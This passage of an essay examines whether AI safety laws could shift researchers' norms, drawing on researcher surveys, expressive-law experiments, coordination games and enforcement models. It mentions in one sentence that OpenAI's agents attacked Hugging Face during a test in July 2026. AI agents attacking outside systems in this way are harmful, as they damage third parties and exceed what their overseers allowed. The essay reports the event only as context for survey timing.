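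There is less evidence about whether researchers want governments to step in. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 international experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. However, the panel included many kinds of experts, and people can think governments are responsible without supporting any particular law. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They nevertheless disagreed about which forms of governance would be appropriate.

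A newer poll is weak evidence that support for slowing down has grown. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews between 1 and 9 October 2026. Nearly 40% thought that development of the most advanced systems should slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. That would be a majority, which AI Impacts did not find in 2024. But even if the 103 were a random sample, chance could shift a figure of 40% by nine or ten points in either direction. The two polls also asked different questions, and a researcher might want the most advanced systems to slow down and the rest of AI to speed up.

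### How far to trust the answers

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer surveys about it, the results exaggerate how worried the field is. For this reason, one commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, was not inclined to change their view of what AI researchers in general think.

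In principle, non-response could overturn this result. Only a tenth of the researchers invited replied, and 72% of them want more safety research, so the share among everyone invited could lie anywhere between 7% and 97%. But the extremes are implausible. For the true share to be below half, researchers who want more safety research would have to be more than two and a half times as likely to reply as the others. If they were twice as likely, the true share would still be 56%.

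AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives some reasons to think that the bias is smaller than this, based on the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts paid people to take part. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely. These differences are much smaller than two and a half to one, although they concern demographic groups rather than opinions. AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on the subject, yet their median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

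That check is persuasive about extinction, but AI Impacts did not report the same one for the priority of safety research. The 2024 survey also had a lower response rate. The University College London survey's rate was lower still, at 4%, and AI Impacts criticises it for choosing its population in a way that outsiders cannot inspect. AI Impacts is defending its own method against a rival, but the criticism seems fair. Even so, bias in who replied probably can't explain why only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. If the true share were 30%, those researchers would have to have been about 14 times less likely to respond than their colleagues.

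The age of the answers is a bigger problem. AI Impacts conducted its survey in December 2024 and published the results more than 18 months later. The survey therefore doesn't measure how researchers reacted when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, or when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow its pace that September. The Cybernews poll came after both events, but it is too small to support firm conclusions.

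Surveys of conference authors also leave out many of the people whose norms matter most. As Portfolio notes, AI Impacts thinks its own sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. Company researchers may not think like the rest. Field and colleagues found that academic researchers were more sceptical than those at frontier laboratories about AI progress becoming explosive. If company staff expect faster progress, they may see more danger in it, which would make them more willing to take care, or a larger reward for developing advanced AI first, which would make them less willing.

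The non-profit Palisade Research has recorded video interviews with 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12 of them, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews show that some insiders are very worried but not how common that worry is.

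Researchers' beliefs are only loosely connected to their conduct. Nanda said he would leave his job if he did not think his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work at Anthropic, left because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Both take the danger seriously, but they drew opposite conclusions about whether to work at an AI company. We cannot predict from an engineer's worry whether she will delay a release or object when her manager cuts a test short.

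The AI Impacts surveys ask how much priority society should give to safety research. The 72% who want more of it have not committed to doing any themselves, since a respondent can answer "much more" while expecting someone else to do the work. Their answers also don't show how careful they are about safety in their own research.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

A survey can detect pluralistic ignorance only if it asks people both what they believe and what they think others believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), by Julian Michael and colleagues, reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked for both on some questions. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced today's chatbots. The survey ran in May and June 2022 and had 480 respondents.

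Respondents' largest error was about scaling, the practice of improving AI systems by giving them more data and computing power. They predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also greatly overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems. They underestimated how many colleagues valued linguistic structure, built-in expert assumptions and ideas from other sciences.

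Respondents tended to overestimate how devoted their field was to bigger models and higher benchmark scores. We would expect this if people infer their colleagues' opinions from their papers, since the most visible papers in 2022 reported on large models and their benchmark results. A researcher who doubted the value of benchmarks but needed to publish would still report her scores, and her readers would assume she valued them. Bicchieri describes the same process for unpopular norms in general, so the metasurvey is decent evidence that AI researchers can be badly wrong about one another's views in the way the case for regulation depends on.

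It is less clear whether researchers also misjudge their colleagues' views on safety. The metasurvey included questions about ethics and AGI, but respondents were almost evenly split on whether AGI was an important concern, so there was no large private majority to overlook. Respondents most clearly misjudged their colleagues' views on which research methods work, and someone who makes that mistake about scaling may still judge her colleagues' patience for safety tests correctly. The results may also be out of date. Michael and colleagues collected the answers in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when a researcher could still go for months without hearing a colleague mention catastrophic risk.

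More recent evidence is anecdotal. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press, although he hears the same people express fear.

Coxon's claim supports only part of the case for pluralistic ignorance, however. If senior researchers admit their fears to colleagues like him, those colleagues already know. The false impression would be limited to people outside these conversations, such as academics, new recruits and staff at other companies. They might be surprised if a government revealed what senior researchers really think. Coxon could also report only on the people he knew.

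There are also reasons to doubt that researchers still think they are alone in worrying. AI Impacts has published evidence of widespread concern since 2017, when its first survey was, by its own account, the 16th most discussed paper in the world. It acknowledges that people have often assumed or claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That assumption is hard to maintain after September 2026, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. Some researchers are also unconcerned. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, but 25% put that chance at zero. A researcher who believes that many colleagues see no danger may therefore be right.

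But facts about the whole field may not correct a mistake about one's own team. An engineer may have read that 72% of conference authors want more safety research and still not know whether the six people she works with would back her if she asked for another month of tests. Whether she asks depends on what she thinks those six people would do. Beliefs about coworkers are also much harder to survey, since a company may not want to ask and employees may not trust it with their answers.

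These surveys therefore leave the central question open. They show that most researchers who answer surveys want more safety research, and that at least some researchers misjudge their colleagues on other matters. They do not measure normative expectations about specific practices, such as whether staff at AI companies think their colleagues would disapprove of a release before dangerous-capability tests were complete. Zhang and colleagues asked about one specific practice, pre-publication review, but only for researchers' own opinions of it. The metasurvey compared researchers' opinions with guesses about those opinions, but its most striking results were about research methods.

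A survey could easily combine the two designs by asking staff at the leading companies whether they think a team should delay a release to finish its tests, and then what percentage of their colleagues they expect to say yes. Suppose that 70% say yes and the average guess is 40%. The staff would then be in pluralistic ignorance, and a rule might work largely by correcting the guess. If 30% say yes and the average guess is also 30%, then on average they are right about their colleagues, and a rule would have to persuade or compel staff to accept delays.

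Researchers could also overestimate how many of their colleagues favor delay. Perhaps only 40% think a team ought to delay, but the average guess is 70%, and many people run the tests mainly because they think their colleagues would be shocked if they didn't. Publishing these figures would then weaken the norm. A government that assumes researchers are secretly more careful than they seem should consider this before trying to make their real opinions public.

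## How a rule could change what researchers expect of one another

A penalty gives researchers a reason to be careful, but a norm changes only when researchers change what they expect of one another. A law might change those expectations through its expressive effect, which is the change in conduct that comes from what the law says about risks, values or expected behaviour rather than from its penalties. Rasmusen notes in *Law, Coercion, and Expression* (2015), a review of two books on why people obey the law, that nobody believes penalties account for all compliance.

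A law could have an expressive effect on AI researchers in several ways. They might learn about the danger, or about their colleagues, from the law. They might use it as a shared plan, so that each can predict what the others will do. Or those who are worried might use it as an excuse to be careful without looking afraid.

### What people learn from a law

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, modelled a government that knows something its citizens do not. Applied to AI, their model starts with an engineer who must decide whether to be careful. Care costs her c, in time and lost publications. It prevents harm of e to other people, and she gives that harm a weight of v, which is high if she is public-spirited and low if she isn't. If the law penalises carelessness, care also saves her a penalty of y. Her colleagues can't observe v, so they guess it from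 what she does, and she cares about their guess. In the simplest version, she is careful if

ve + y + m(H − S) > c

Here H is the average v of people who are careful, S is the average v of people who are not, and m is how much she cares what others think of her. H reflects the honour of doing the right thing, and S reflects the stigma of failing to.

The gap between H and S depends on how common care is. If almost everyone is careful, the few who aren't must be unusually selfish, so carelessness brings heavy stigma. If almost no one is careful, the few who are earn great honour. Assuming most people have a middling v, esteem is weakest as a motive when care and carelessness are both common, because neither then reveals much about a person. In the simple esteem model above, careful people always gained more esteem as their numbers grew, but in this one they do so only once care is common enough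 for stigma to matter more than honour.

In the formula, the harm, e, and the esteem, m(H − S), depend on beliefs that a law could change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer's v is 0.5, her cost of care is 5, and the esteem is worth 1. If she thinks carelessness does harm of 4, care is worth 2 + 1 = 3 to her, so she is careless. A penalty of 1 raises this to 4, which is still too little. But if she also infers from the penalty that the true harm is 7, care is worth 3.5 + 1 + 1 = 5.5, and she becomes careful.

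She might also conclude that the government imposed the penalty because many of her colleagues are careless. Her own carelessness would then make her stand out less. If this cuts the value of esteem from 1 to 0.2, care is worth only 4.7, and she stays careless even though she takes the danger more seriously than before.

Bénabou and Tirole conclude that a government should make penalties tougher than it otherwise would if people will mainly learn from them how harmful the conduct is. It should make them milder if people will mainly learn how well others behave, since a mild penalty suggests that most people need no threats. Advocates of AI regulation hope a law will show researchers both that the danger is great and that other researchers take it seriously. A heavy penalty helps convince researchers of the danger, but it may also make them doubt that their colleagues take it seriously.

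The problem is worse for conduct that inspectors can't see. Bénabou and Tirole consider two activities, one the government can check and one only other citizens can observe. In an AI company, the government can check whether a team filed a test report, but only the team knows how hard it looked for problems. If strict penalties for missing reports lead engineers to think people in their field are selfish, the norm of looking hard will weaken. If the penalties instead convince them that unsafe models are more dangerous than they had thought, the norm will strengthen, because each engineer will care more about the harm and may judge careless colleagues more severely.

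Laboratory evidence suggests that penalties can raise or lower people's expectations of one another. Bénabou and Tirole describe a 2013 experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele, in which pairs of players chose how much effort to put into a task whose result depended on whoever did less. When the experimenters imposed penalties for shirking, players worked harder and expected their partners to do the same. In another version, a well-meaning third party who had seen the previous round decided whether to impose the penalties. Players who had been working hard then took the penalties as a sign that their partners had not, and reduced their own effort. A law passed after a scandal at one AI company might similarly persuade careful researchers elsewhere that carelessness is more common than they had thought.

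The UK's COVID-19 lockdown is a more encouraging case. According to Bénabou and Tirole, the public had greatly underestimated how many people supported social distancing. *How laws affect the perception of norms* (Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, 2021) found that after the lockdown began, many more survey respondents believed that most other people approved of such measures. People also moved around less, which the researchers linked to the change in perceived approval rather than to the weakly enforced rules themselves. The law seems to have worked partly by correcting a mistake about other people's opinions, which is close to what advocates of AI regulation hope for.

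However, people also had many other sources of information in those weeks. The economists Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger note that when a law changes, other things that shape norms, such as media debate, may change with it. The same caveat applies to a 2017 study by Tankard and Paluck, which found that the US Supreme Court's ruling in favour of same-sex marriage changed what Americans thought other Americans accepted, but not their own attitudes.

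A change in what researchers believe about their colleagues' views would be enough to move Bicchieri's conditional followers. But if a ruling leaves everyone's own attitude unchanged, the new belief may be more accurate than the old one, or it may be a new mistake. Researchers who wrongly came to believe that most of their colleagues favoured a law might act on that belief for a while, then learn the truth from one another.

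### What if researchers know more than legislators?

During the pandemic, governments had advisers who knew far more about the virus than most of the public did. AI researchers, by contrast, often know more about AI than the legislators who regulate it. An engineer who hears that her government thinks large models are dangerous may conclude only that ministers have read the same warnings she has. If so, her estimate of e in the model would not change.

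A government can know things about researchers that they don't know about each other. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this advantage may come from having observed how a representative sample of people behaved. A regulator that received test results and accident reports from every leading AI company would have that kind of knowledge, whereas an engineer knows her own team and hears rumours about other teams.

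The regulator could also publish what it knows about how much researchers care about safety. Bénabou and Tirole warn that people have reason to discount such announcements, because even a benevolent government will want to publish good news about people's conduct and withhold bad news. If it says nothing, people will suspect the worst. A regulator might avoid this problem by promising in advance to publish its findings whatever they are, but it would then risk announcing that researchers care less about safety than their colleagues had hoped.

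A law can also change how people judge one another without teaching them anything about the danger. *Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2023) compared people's judgements of acts just within and just beyond a legal limit. If the limit for drivers is a blood alcohol content of 0.08%, driving at 0.081% is hardly more dangerous than driving at 0.079%. If people judge it much more harshly, the law is probably the reason. Experiments with 7,000 people in the UK, the US and China showed that laws can change social norms.

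To measure norms rather than private opinions, the researchers asked participants to rate an act on a four-point scale from "very socially appropriate" to "very socially inappropriate". Participants could earn a bonus only by choosing the most common rating, so they had a financial reason to report what they thought others would recognise as the shared opinion rather than their own. A weakness of this method is that participants could match each other just by calling every illegal act inappropriate. So the researchers also used a second method, in which one group gave its own opinions without a bonus and another group could earn a bonus by guessing the first group's most common answer.

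The 2021 working paper of *Law and Norms* by Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger gives detailed results for 1,248 people in three UK samples. Ratings run from +1 for "very appropriate" to −1 for "very inappropriate", with neighbouring ratings 0.67 apart. The table shows how far the average rating fell between an act that was just legal and one that was just illegal. The ranges cover the different samples and methods.

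| Legal limit | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Sale of alcohol | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Undeclared cash at customs | Just below the limit | Just above the limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Drink driving | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 |
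| Speeding on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

For the first three limits, ratings fell by more than a whole step on the scale when behavior exceeded the legal limit. The effects for driving were generally smaller, and among students the effect for speeding was not statistically significant. Arbitrary limits unconnected to the law did not produce similar falls. *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?* (Goerges, Lane and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the general effect with about 4,000 online participants and found little evidence that it differed by gender or race.

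Lane and colleagues explain these results by arguing that someone who knowingly crosses a legal limit risks a penalty and a criminal record, so observers infer that he cares less about others than someone who stops just short of it. In a further experiment, participants did judge lawbreakers to be less trustworthy, honest and altruistic. This explanation does not require legislators to be experts, since an engineer may disagree with where a compute threshold is set and still think less of a colleague who knowingly ignores it.

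The effect could be weaker in an AI company than this evidence indicates. A shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a child can get a criminal record, but AI laws usually bind companies, and outsiders may never learn which engineer cut a test short. In the researchers' model, lawbreakers also lose less esteem if people may break the law by accident or if officials can't measure violations precisely. The researchers suggest that this helps explain the weaker results for driving. A compute threshold could have the same problem if developers and regulators disagreed about how to count the computation that went into a model.

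The experiments also give little reason to expect care beyond the legal minimum. Participants rated a sale of alcohol much the same whether the customer was one month over 18 or a few months over. If AI researchers treated a compute threshold the same way, they would respect a team that stayed well below it no more than one that stopped just short. A norm of taking more care as models get larger might turn into a habit of staying under the threshold.

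A change in norms also doesn't guarantee a change in conduct. In 2014, Scotland cut its limit for drivers from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood. Streetsblog California's *Success of Drunk Driving Laws Is Limited If Drivers Have No Alternatives* (2021) reports that UK researchers examined crash reports, arrests and breath tests and found no effect on drink driving or collisions. Those records measure what drivers did, not what they thought of one another, so the norm may still have changed. But as the article's title suggests, people also need a practical way to comply. An engineer may think her colleagues want her to run more tests and still skip them because her company gives her no time or computing power.

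### A plan that everyone can expect everyone to follow

The legal scholar Richard McAdams, whose book is one of the two that Rasmusen reviews, argues that a law can change conduct by making one of several possible outcomes stand out. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Each would like to go first, but neither wants a collision. If a sign tells one of them to give way, she expects the other to go, so she does better to wait. The other expects her to wait, so he does better to go. Both have reason to follow the sign even if no police are nearby. Game theorists call such an outcome a focal point because people expect each other to choose the one that stands out.

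The theory applies to AI if careful and careless conduct are both equilibria. In Grace's mixed game, each player holds back only if they are more than 80% sure the other will too. If a law requiring both to hold back raised their confidence from 75% to 85%, both would hold back, even with no fine and no new information about AI.

For this to work, the law has to be public. If a regulator writes privately to two companies and asks each to hold back, company A doesn't know whether company B received a letter. Even if A finds out that B did, B may not know that A knows, and so may doubt that A will rely on it. When a legislature publishes a law, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that each company knows about the law, knows that the other knows about it, knows that the other knows this too, and so on.

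McAdams and Janice Nadler tested the idea in a 2005 experiment with a game much like the one at the bridge. Players became more likely to choose an outcome when a message from outside the game pointed to it, although nobody would punish them for ignoring it. The joint-task experiment by Galbiati, Schlag and van der Weele also fits the theory, since the experimenters' penalties raised players' expectations of each other. But these games had only a few clear options, and players knew what following the message would involve.

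AI companies would often be unsure what their rivals would do under a law. If the law required "reasonable care," a company could not tell from it whether its rivals would test a model for a week or for two months. Companies could coordinate on a law only if it described the tests in enough detail for each to predict what the others would do. But a legislature that describes today's tests in detail may have to amend the law when better ones appear.

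People may also settle on a norm that differs from the law. Lane and colleagues observe that drivers in many countries consider it acceptable to go slightly over the speed limit, so 74 mph might seem fine where the limit is 70. If AI companies learned that a regulator would accept a two-page summary in place of full test results, they would come to expect two-page summaries from each other. The law would then have helped them coordinate on a lower standard of care than it required.

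A law can't work as a focal point if companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a focal point has to be an equilibrium. It may also fail when a competitor is abroad. A law in one country may lead companies there to expect more care from one another, but it gives them little reason to expect more from a competitor that it doesn't bind.

### An excuse to be careful

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2017 that "there's no fire alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Grace (2021) quoted his essay at length to dispute it. They disagree about how people come to act on a danger when they are afraid of looking foolish. An engineer who would like to delay a release but doesn't want to seem timid is in the same situation.

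Yudkowsky started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley reported in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire while the experimenters piped smoke into the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. But five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time.

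If each student in a group of three had independently had a 75% chance of raising the alarm, at least one would have done so more than 98% of the time. Yudkowsky attributed the students' inaction to pluralistic ignorance, in which each student tried to look calm and took the others' calm as a sign that there was no emergency. Grace notes that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that people fail to recognise a danger at all when those around them are relaxed.

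Yudkowsky thought that fire alarms overcome this problem. He argued that an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it makes the fire common knowledge, so people can leave without embarrassment. He believed that people were responding to AI like the students in the smoke, and that no advance in the technology would ever be an alarm that made concern respectable all at once.

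Grace doubted that fire alarms work like this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, but left quickly when a person in a vest told them to. She also argued that people who have seen others ignore alarms can't be confident that everyone will treat the next one as a reason to leave.

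Grace thinks people leave schools and dormitories when an alarm sounds largely because an authority has decided they must. Anyone who stays will end up arguing with the fire brigade or the university police, so even someone who is sure there is no fire has a reason to go. Other people therefore can't tell from someone's leaving how frightened they are. Grace gives a similar example of parents who promise a teenager $1,000 for finishing high school without doing certain reckless things. The money may itself motivate the teenager, but it also gives them a reason they can offer for refusing when friends suggest doing one of those things.

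A law could give AI engineers an excuse to be cautious. If an engineer asks for another month of tests, her colleagues may think her timid. If the law requires that month, she can say the company has no choice, and she can complain about the rule while privately welcoming it.

The authority must first be willing to look cautious. Grace suggests that this is easier at a distance, because someone who writes a cautious policy for other people, long before any emergency, shows little sign of fear. She therefore recommends that where people on the spot are likely to underreact, policies be made "from a distance" or by people who have no reason to be afraid.

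For AI, legislators could decide in advance what a company must do if tests show that a model can, say, break into computer networks. An engineer who discovered this in the week of a launch would only have to report the result, not persuade anyone that it justified a delay, because people with no stake in the launch would have settled that months before. Grace notes that people can also get some of this benefit by committing themselves early. A company could do so in a published policy, but it could change the policy as the launch approached, which it could not do with a law.

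People who write rules at a distance from the research may misjudge the danger. Grace sees no reason to expect an authority to judge the risk from AI better than anyone else, just as a dormitory's fire alarm is no better than a random person at telling whether burnt toast calls for the fire brigade. False alarms may also make people less careful. She recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that by the last she was fairly unconcerned about fire. Engineers who had delayed several releases because of a badly chosen test might likewise take a good test less seriously.

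Grace's evidence about authority is weak, consisting mainly of films, anecdotes and her own intuitions. She also guesses that fire alarms mostly help by alerting people who have seen no other sign of a fire, for example because they are asleep. The smoke experiment is better evidence that people hold back when others seem calm, but it did not test whether a law would change that.

The excuse protects a worried engineer because her colleagues can't tell whether she is worried or merely obeying the law. But this also makes a norm harder to build, since her conduct can't show them that she is worried. A whole team might run the required tests while each member believes that the others consider the tests a nuisance. They would have the empirical expectations that a norm requires, but not the normative ones. If the government repealed the law, they would lose their excuse and might go back to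 keeping quiet. A rule might avoid this by giving engineers an occasion to speak frankly, for instance by requiring each of them to state in writing what worries her about a model before its release.

### What makes a government's signal credible

Researchers will learn little from a law if they think a government with no interest in AI safety would also have passed it, perhaps to seem concerned. The same problem appears in Bénabou and Tirole's model, where people can't learn from a law how closely others watch and judge their conduct, because every government would like them to think others are watching closely.

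Researchers can learn more about how worried a government is from a rule that costs it something. Suppose any government gains 3 from looking concerned about AI. A government that fears a catastrophe also values a licensing rule at 10 for its own sake, while an indifferent one values it at 1. Both will make a speech, because a speech costs nothing. But if licensing costs 6 in lost investment, the fearful government gains 10 + 3 − 6 = 7 from it, and the indifferent one loses 2. Researchers who see the government adopt licensing can then infer that it fears a catastrophe.

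Researchers could not infer this if the government had another motive. If licensing also protected large domestic companies from competition, and any government valued that protection at 4, the indifferent government would gain 2 by adopting licensing. Researchers who suspected such a motive would be right to infer nothing about the danger from the rule, however much the government gave up to adopt it.

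Enforcement is one of these costs, and Lane and colleagues predict from their model that a law has less expressive effect when the authorities tolerate violations. But the UK lockdown seems to have changed perceptions despite weak enforcement, perhaps because so many people already supported it. If most AI researchers privately wanted a rule, a government might not need to spend much on enforcing it. If they didn't, they would take lax enforcement as a sign that officials didn't care much about the rule either.

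A rule's durability matters because researchers need time to adapt. A company has little reason to train its staff in careful methods, or to hire people who know them, if it expects the next government to repeal the rule that calls for them. A law supported by several parties is more credible because a new government is less likely to repeal it.

Even a short-lived law can do lasting harm. Bénabou and Tirole describe research by Besley, Jensen and Persson (2023) on local taxes in Britain. Compliance was about 97% before 1990, when the government replaced a property-based tax with a very unpopular poll tax that lasted until 1993. Evasion rose to about 15% and was still above its old level in 2009, long after the property-based tax had returned. Councils with the strongest initial backlash remained less compliant than others throughout. An AI rule that researchers despised might likewise make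 them less willing to follow later, better rules.

Researchers' reactions also depend on who makes the rule. Nadler (2017), in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups*, argues that people seldom respond to a law as isolated individuals, and that their attitude to it depends on the groups they are committed to. If AI engineers saw a law as an attack on their field by outsiders, they might resent it to show loyalty to each other. Baum's advice to choose messengers whom researchers respect would apply to legislation as well as persuasion.

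An experiment by Tyran and Feld (2006), which Bénabou and Tirole also describe, suggests a further reason to involve researchers. Participants could contribute to a common fund or leave it to others, and the penalties for freeloading were too small to deter anyone. The penalties had no effect when the experimenters imposed them, but contributions rose significantly when participants chose them by a vote. More votes for the penalties led people to expect more compliance from others, and those expectations largely explained how much they gave.

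AI researchers could learn more about one another's views from a law that many of them had publicly supported than from the same law introduced by a ministry. Their employers' support would be harder to interpret, since a large company may favour a rule because its smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

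## How strict a rule should be, and how fast it should tighten

Researchers can learn more about a government's fears from a rule that requires a large sacrifice than from one that requires a small one, which may give a government that fears a catastrophe a reason to start with a strict rule. But a strict rule also demands more of the people it covers, and regulators often depend on those same people to learn who is breaking it.

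### When the witnesses are colleagues

An inspector can read an AI company's test report, but usually only the staff know whether a team rushed the tests or skipped those it expected its AI to fail. Acemoglu and Jackson (2014) modelled laws that depend on witnesses like these in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*.

Each engineer has a preferred amount of corner-cutting, and she chooses how much to do before she is randomly paired with a colleague. She loses by departing from her preference and by differing from her colleague, since a thorough tester and a hasty one get in each other's way. The law sets a cap on corner-cutting. Inspectors occasionally discover a violation themselves. Otherwise they learn of it only if the violator's colleague reports it, and a colleague who is also above the cap keeps quiet because an investigation would expose her too. When inspectors learn of a violation,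 the violator pays a fine and must cut back to the cap.

A violator's risk of being caught therefore depends on how many others break the law. If everyone else obeys, her colleague is sure to report her, so full compliance is an equilibrium even if inspectors never find anything. If many engineers break the law, each of them has a good chance of working with someone who will say nothing. Unless the fine is above a critical level, the model also has equilibria in which a sizeable share of people break the law.

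Suppose a company is in the worst of these equilibria. If the government lowers the cap slightly, obeying becomes harder, so more engineers break the law. Those who still obey cut fewer corners, so average carelessness may rise or fall. Lawbreaking decreases only if engineers fear each other's carelessness so much that they obey in order to be able to report it. If the government instead raises the fine slightly, fewer engineers break the law, but those who still do cut more corners. This is because they choose their conduct to suit the colleagues who won't report them, and only the most careless of those colleagues are left. A fine above the critical level avoids this problem because full compliance is then the only equilibrium.

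The case for tightening a law gradually comes from a second version of the model, in which newcomers work with people who formed their habits under the old law. Those people are exempt from the new cap if they obeyed the old one. In an invented example, suppose existing staff cut corners at level 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Newcomers care only about fitting in, and when two colleagues' levels differ, each loses the square of the difference. Inspectors find 5% of violations, and the fine is 20.

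If the government cuts the cap to 1, a newcomer who obeys differs from her older colleague by 4 and loses 16. If she works at level 5 instead, her colleague won't report her, because the colleague would also lose 16 if she dropped to 1. Her only risk is a 5% chance of an inspection, after which she would pay the fine of 20 and lose 16 from the mismatch anyway. Her expected loss is 0.05 × (16 + 20) = 1.8, so she breaks the law, as do the other newcomers. When the next group arrives, none of these lawbreakers is in a position to report the new arrivals.

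Now suppose the government cuts the cap only to 4. A newcomer loses 1 by obeying and 0.05 × (1 + 20) = 1.05 by working at level 5, so she obeys. The next newcomers join colleagues at level 4 and face the same choice when the cap falls to 3. After four such steps everyone is at level 1, although the fine, the inspectors and the engineers' preferences are the same as in the abrupt case. A colleague would now have good reason to report a newcomer who went back to level 5.

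Acemoglu and Jackson prove this contrast only for people who care much more about fitting in than about their own preferences, rarely meet an inspector, and look only to their predecessors. They think the general point holds more widely. But if newcomers also care about fitting in with those who join after them, their expectations of the future matter too, and there may be more than one outcome. A strict law might then succeed at once by serving as a focal point for those expectations. This seems more likely in a young laboratory, where most staff have few old habits to match.

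History offers some support for the model. Acemoglu and Jackson note that Louis XIII outlawed duelling in France in 1626 and that he and his successor executed officers who took part. Yet one historian reports 10,000 duels among French officers in the last 30 years of Louis XIV's reign. The authorities saw few duels themselves and relied on reports from participants and bystanders, who mostly accepted the custom. Civil rights laws in the American South also conflicted with local norms but fundamentally changed them. Acemoglu and Jackson attribute successes like this partly to the resources behind the law. A government that can afford its own inspectors has more freedom to set rules much stricter than current practice.

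In the model, the careful norm slowly fades after the law is repealed, because the only equilibrium without a law depends on what people prefer. If engineers gave a tenth of the weight to their own preferences and the rest to fitting in, the norm would move a tenth of the remaining distance toward those preferences with each new group. So the model supports only the weaker claim for regulation, that while the rule is in force, a norm can guide conduct inspectors can't see.

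### Making it easier to report

An engineer who reports her team may lose her job or her friends, and her company will probably pay the fine instead of the careless colleague. Acemoglu and Jackson find that when reporting harms the person who does it, people ignore violations just above the cap, so the real limit is looser than the written one. A government can offset this by rewarding people who report. It can also offer an amnesty to violators who come forward, which greatly increases reporting in the model. An amnesty would matter in an AI company because the people who ran a rushed test often know the most about it.

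Reporting also becomes rarer when violators can find one another. This could happen in AI if cautious engineers left careless teams, or if a company moved them all into a separate safety department. Either move might make sense for the people involved, but the careless teams would lose the colleagues who might have reported them.

An overly strict rule can also weaken a good one. Suppose a law requires engineers to log every minor experiment and almost nobody does. An engineer who wants to report that her team skipped a test for dangerous capabilities might keep quiet, because investigators could check her own logs. Acemoglu and Jackson show that a very strict second law can increase violations of the first for this reason. A second law about as strict as the first reduces those violations, because people have more reason to obey both if doing so leaves them free to report others.

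### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

The advice to start close to current practice has a limit, because a rule can also be too weak. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled two firms that build a product in sequence. A developer makes a general-purpose model and gives it some level of performance and safety. A specialist then adapts it for a field such as medicine or law, and can improve both. The firms share the revenue. The government may set a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the specialist's finished product, or both.

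In their basic example, each unit of safety earns one unit of revenue, which the firms split equally, and a firm that adds x units of safety pays x². The table shows the outcome under several rules. The payoffs exclude the 0.19 that each firm also earns from performance in every row.

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
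|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 for the developer | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

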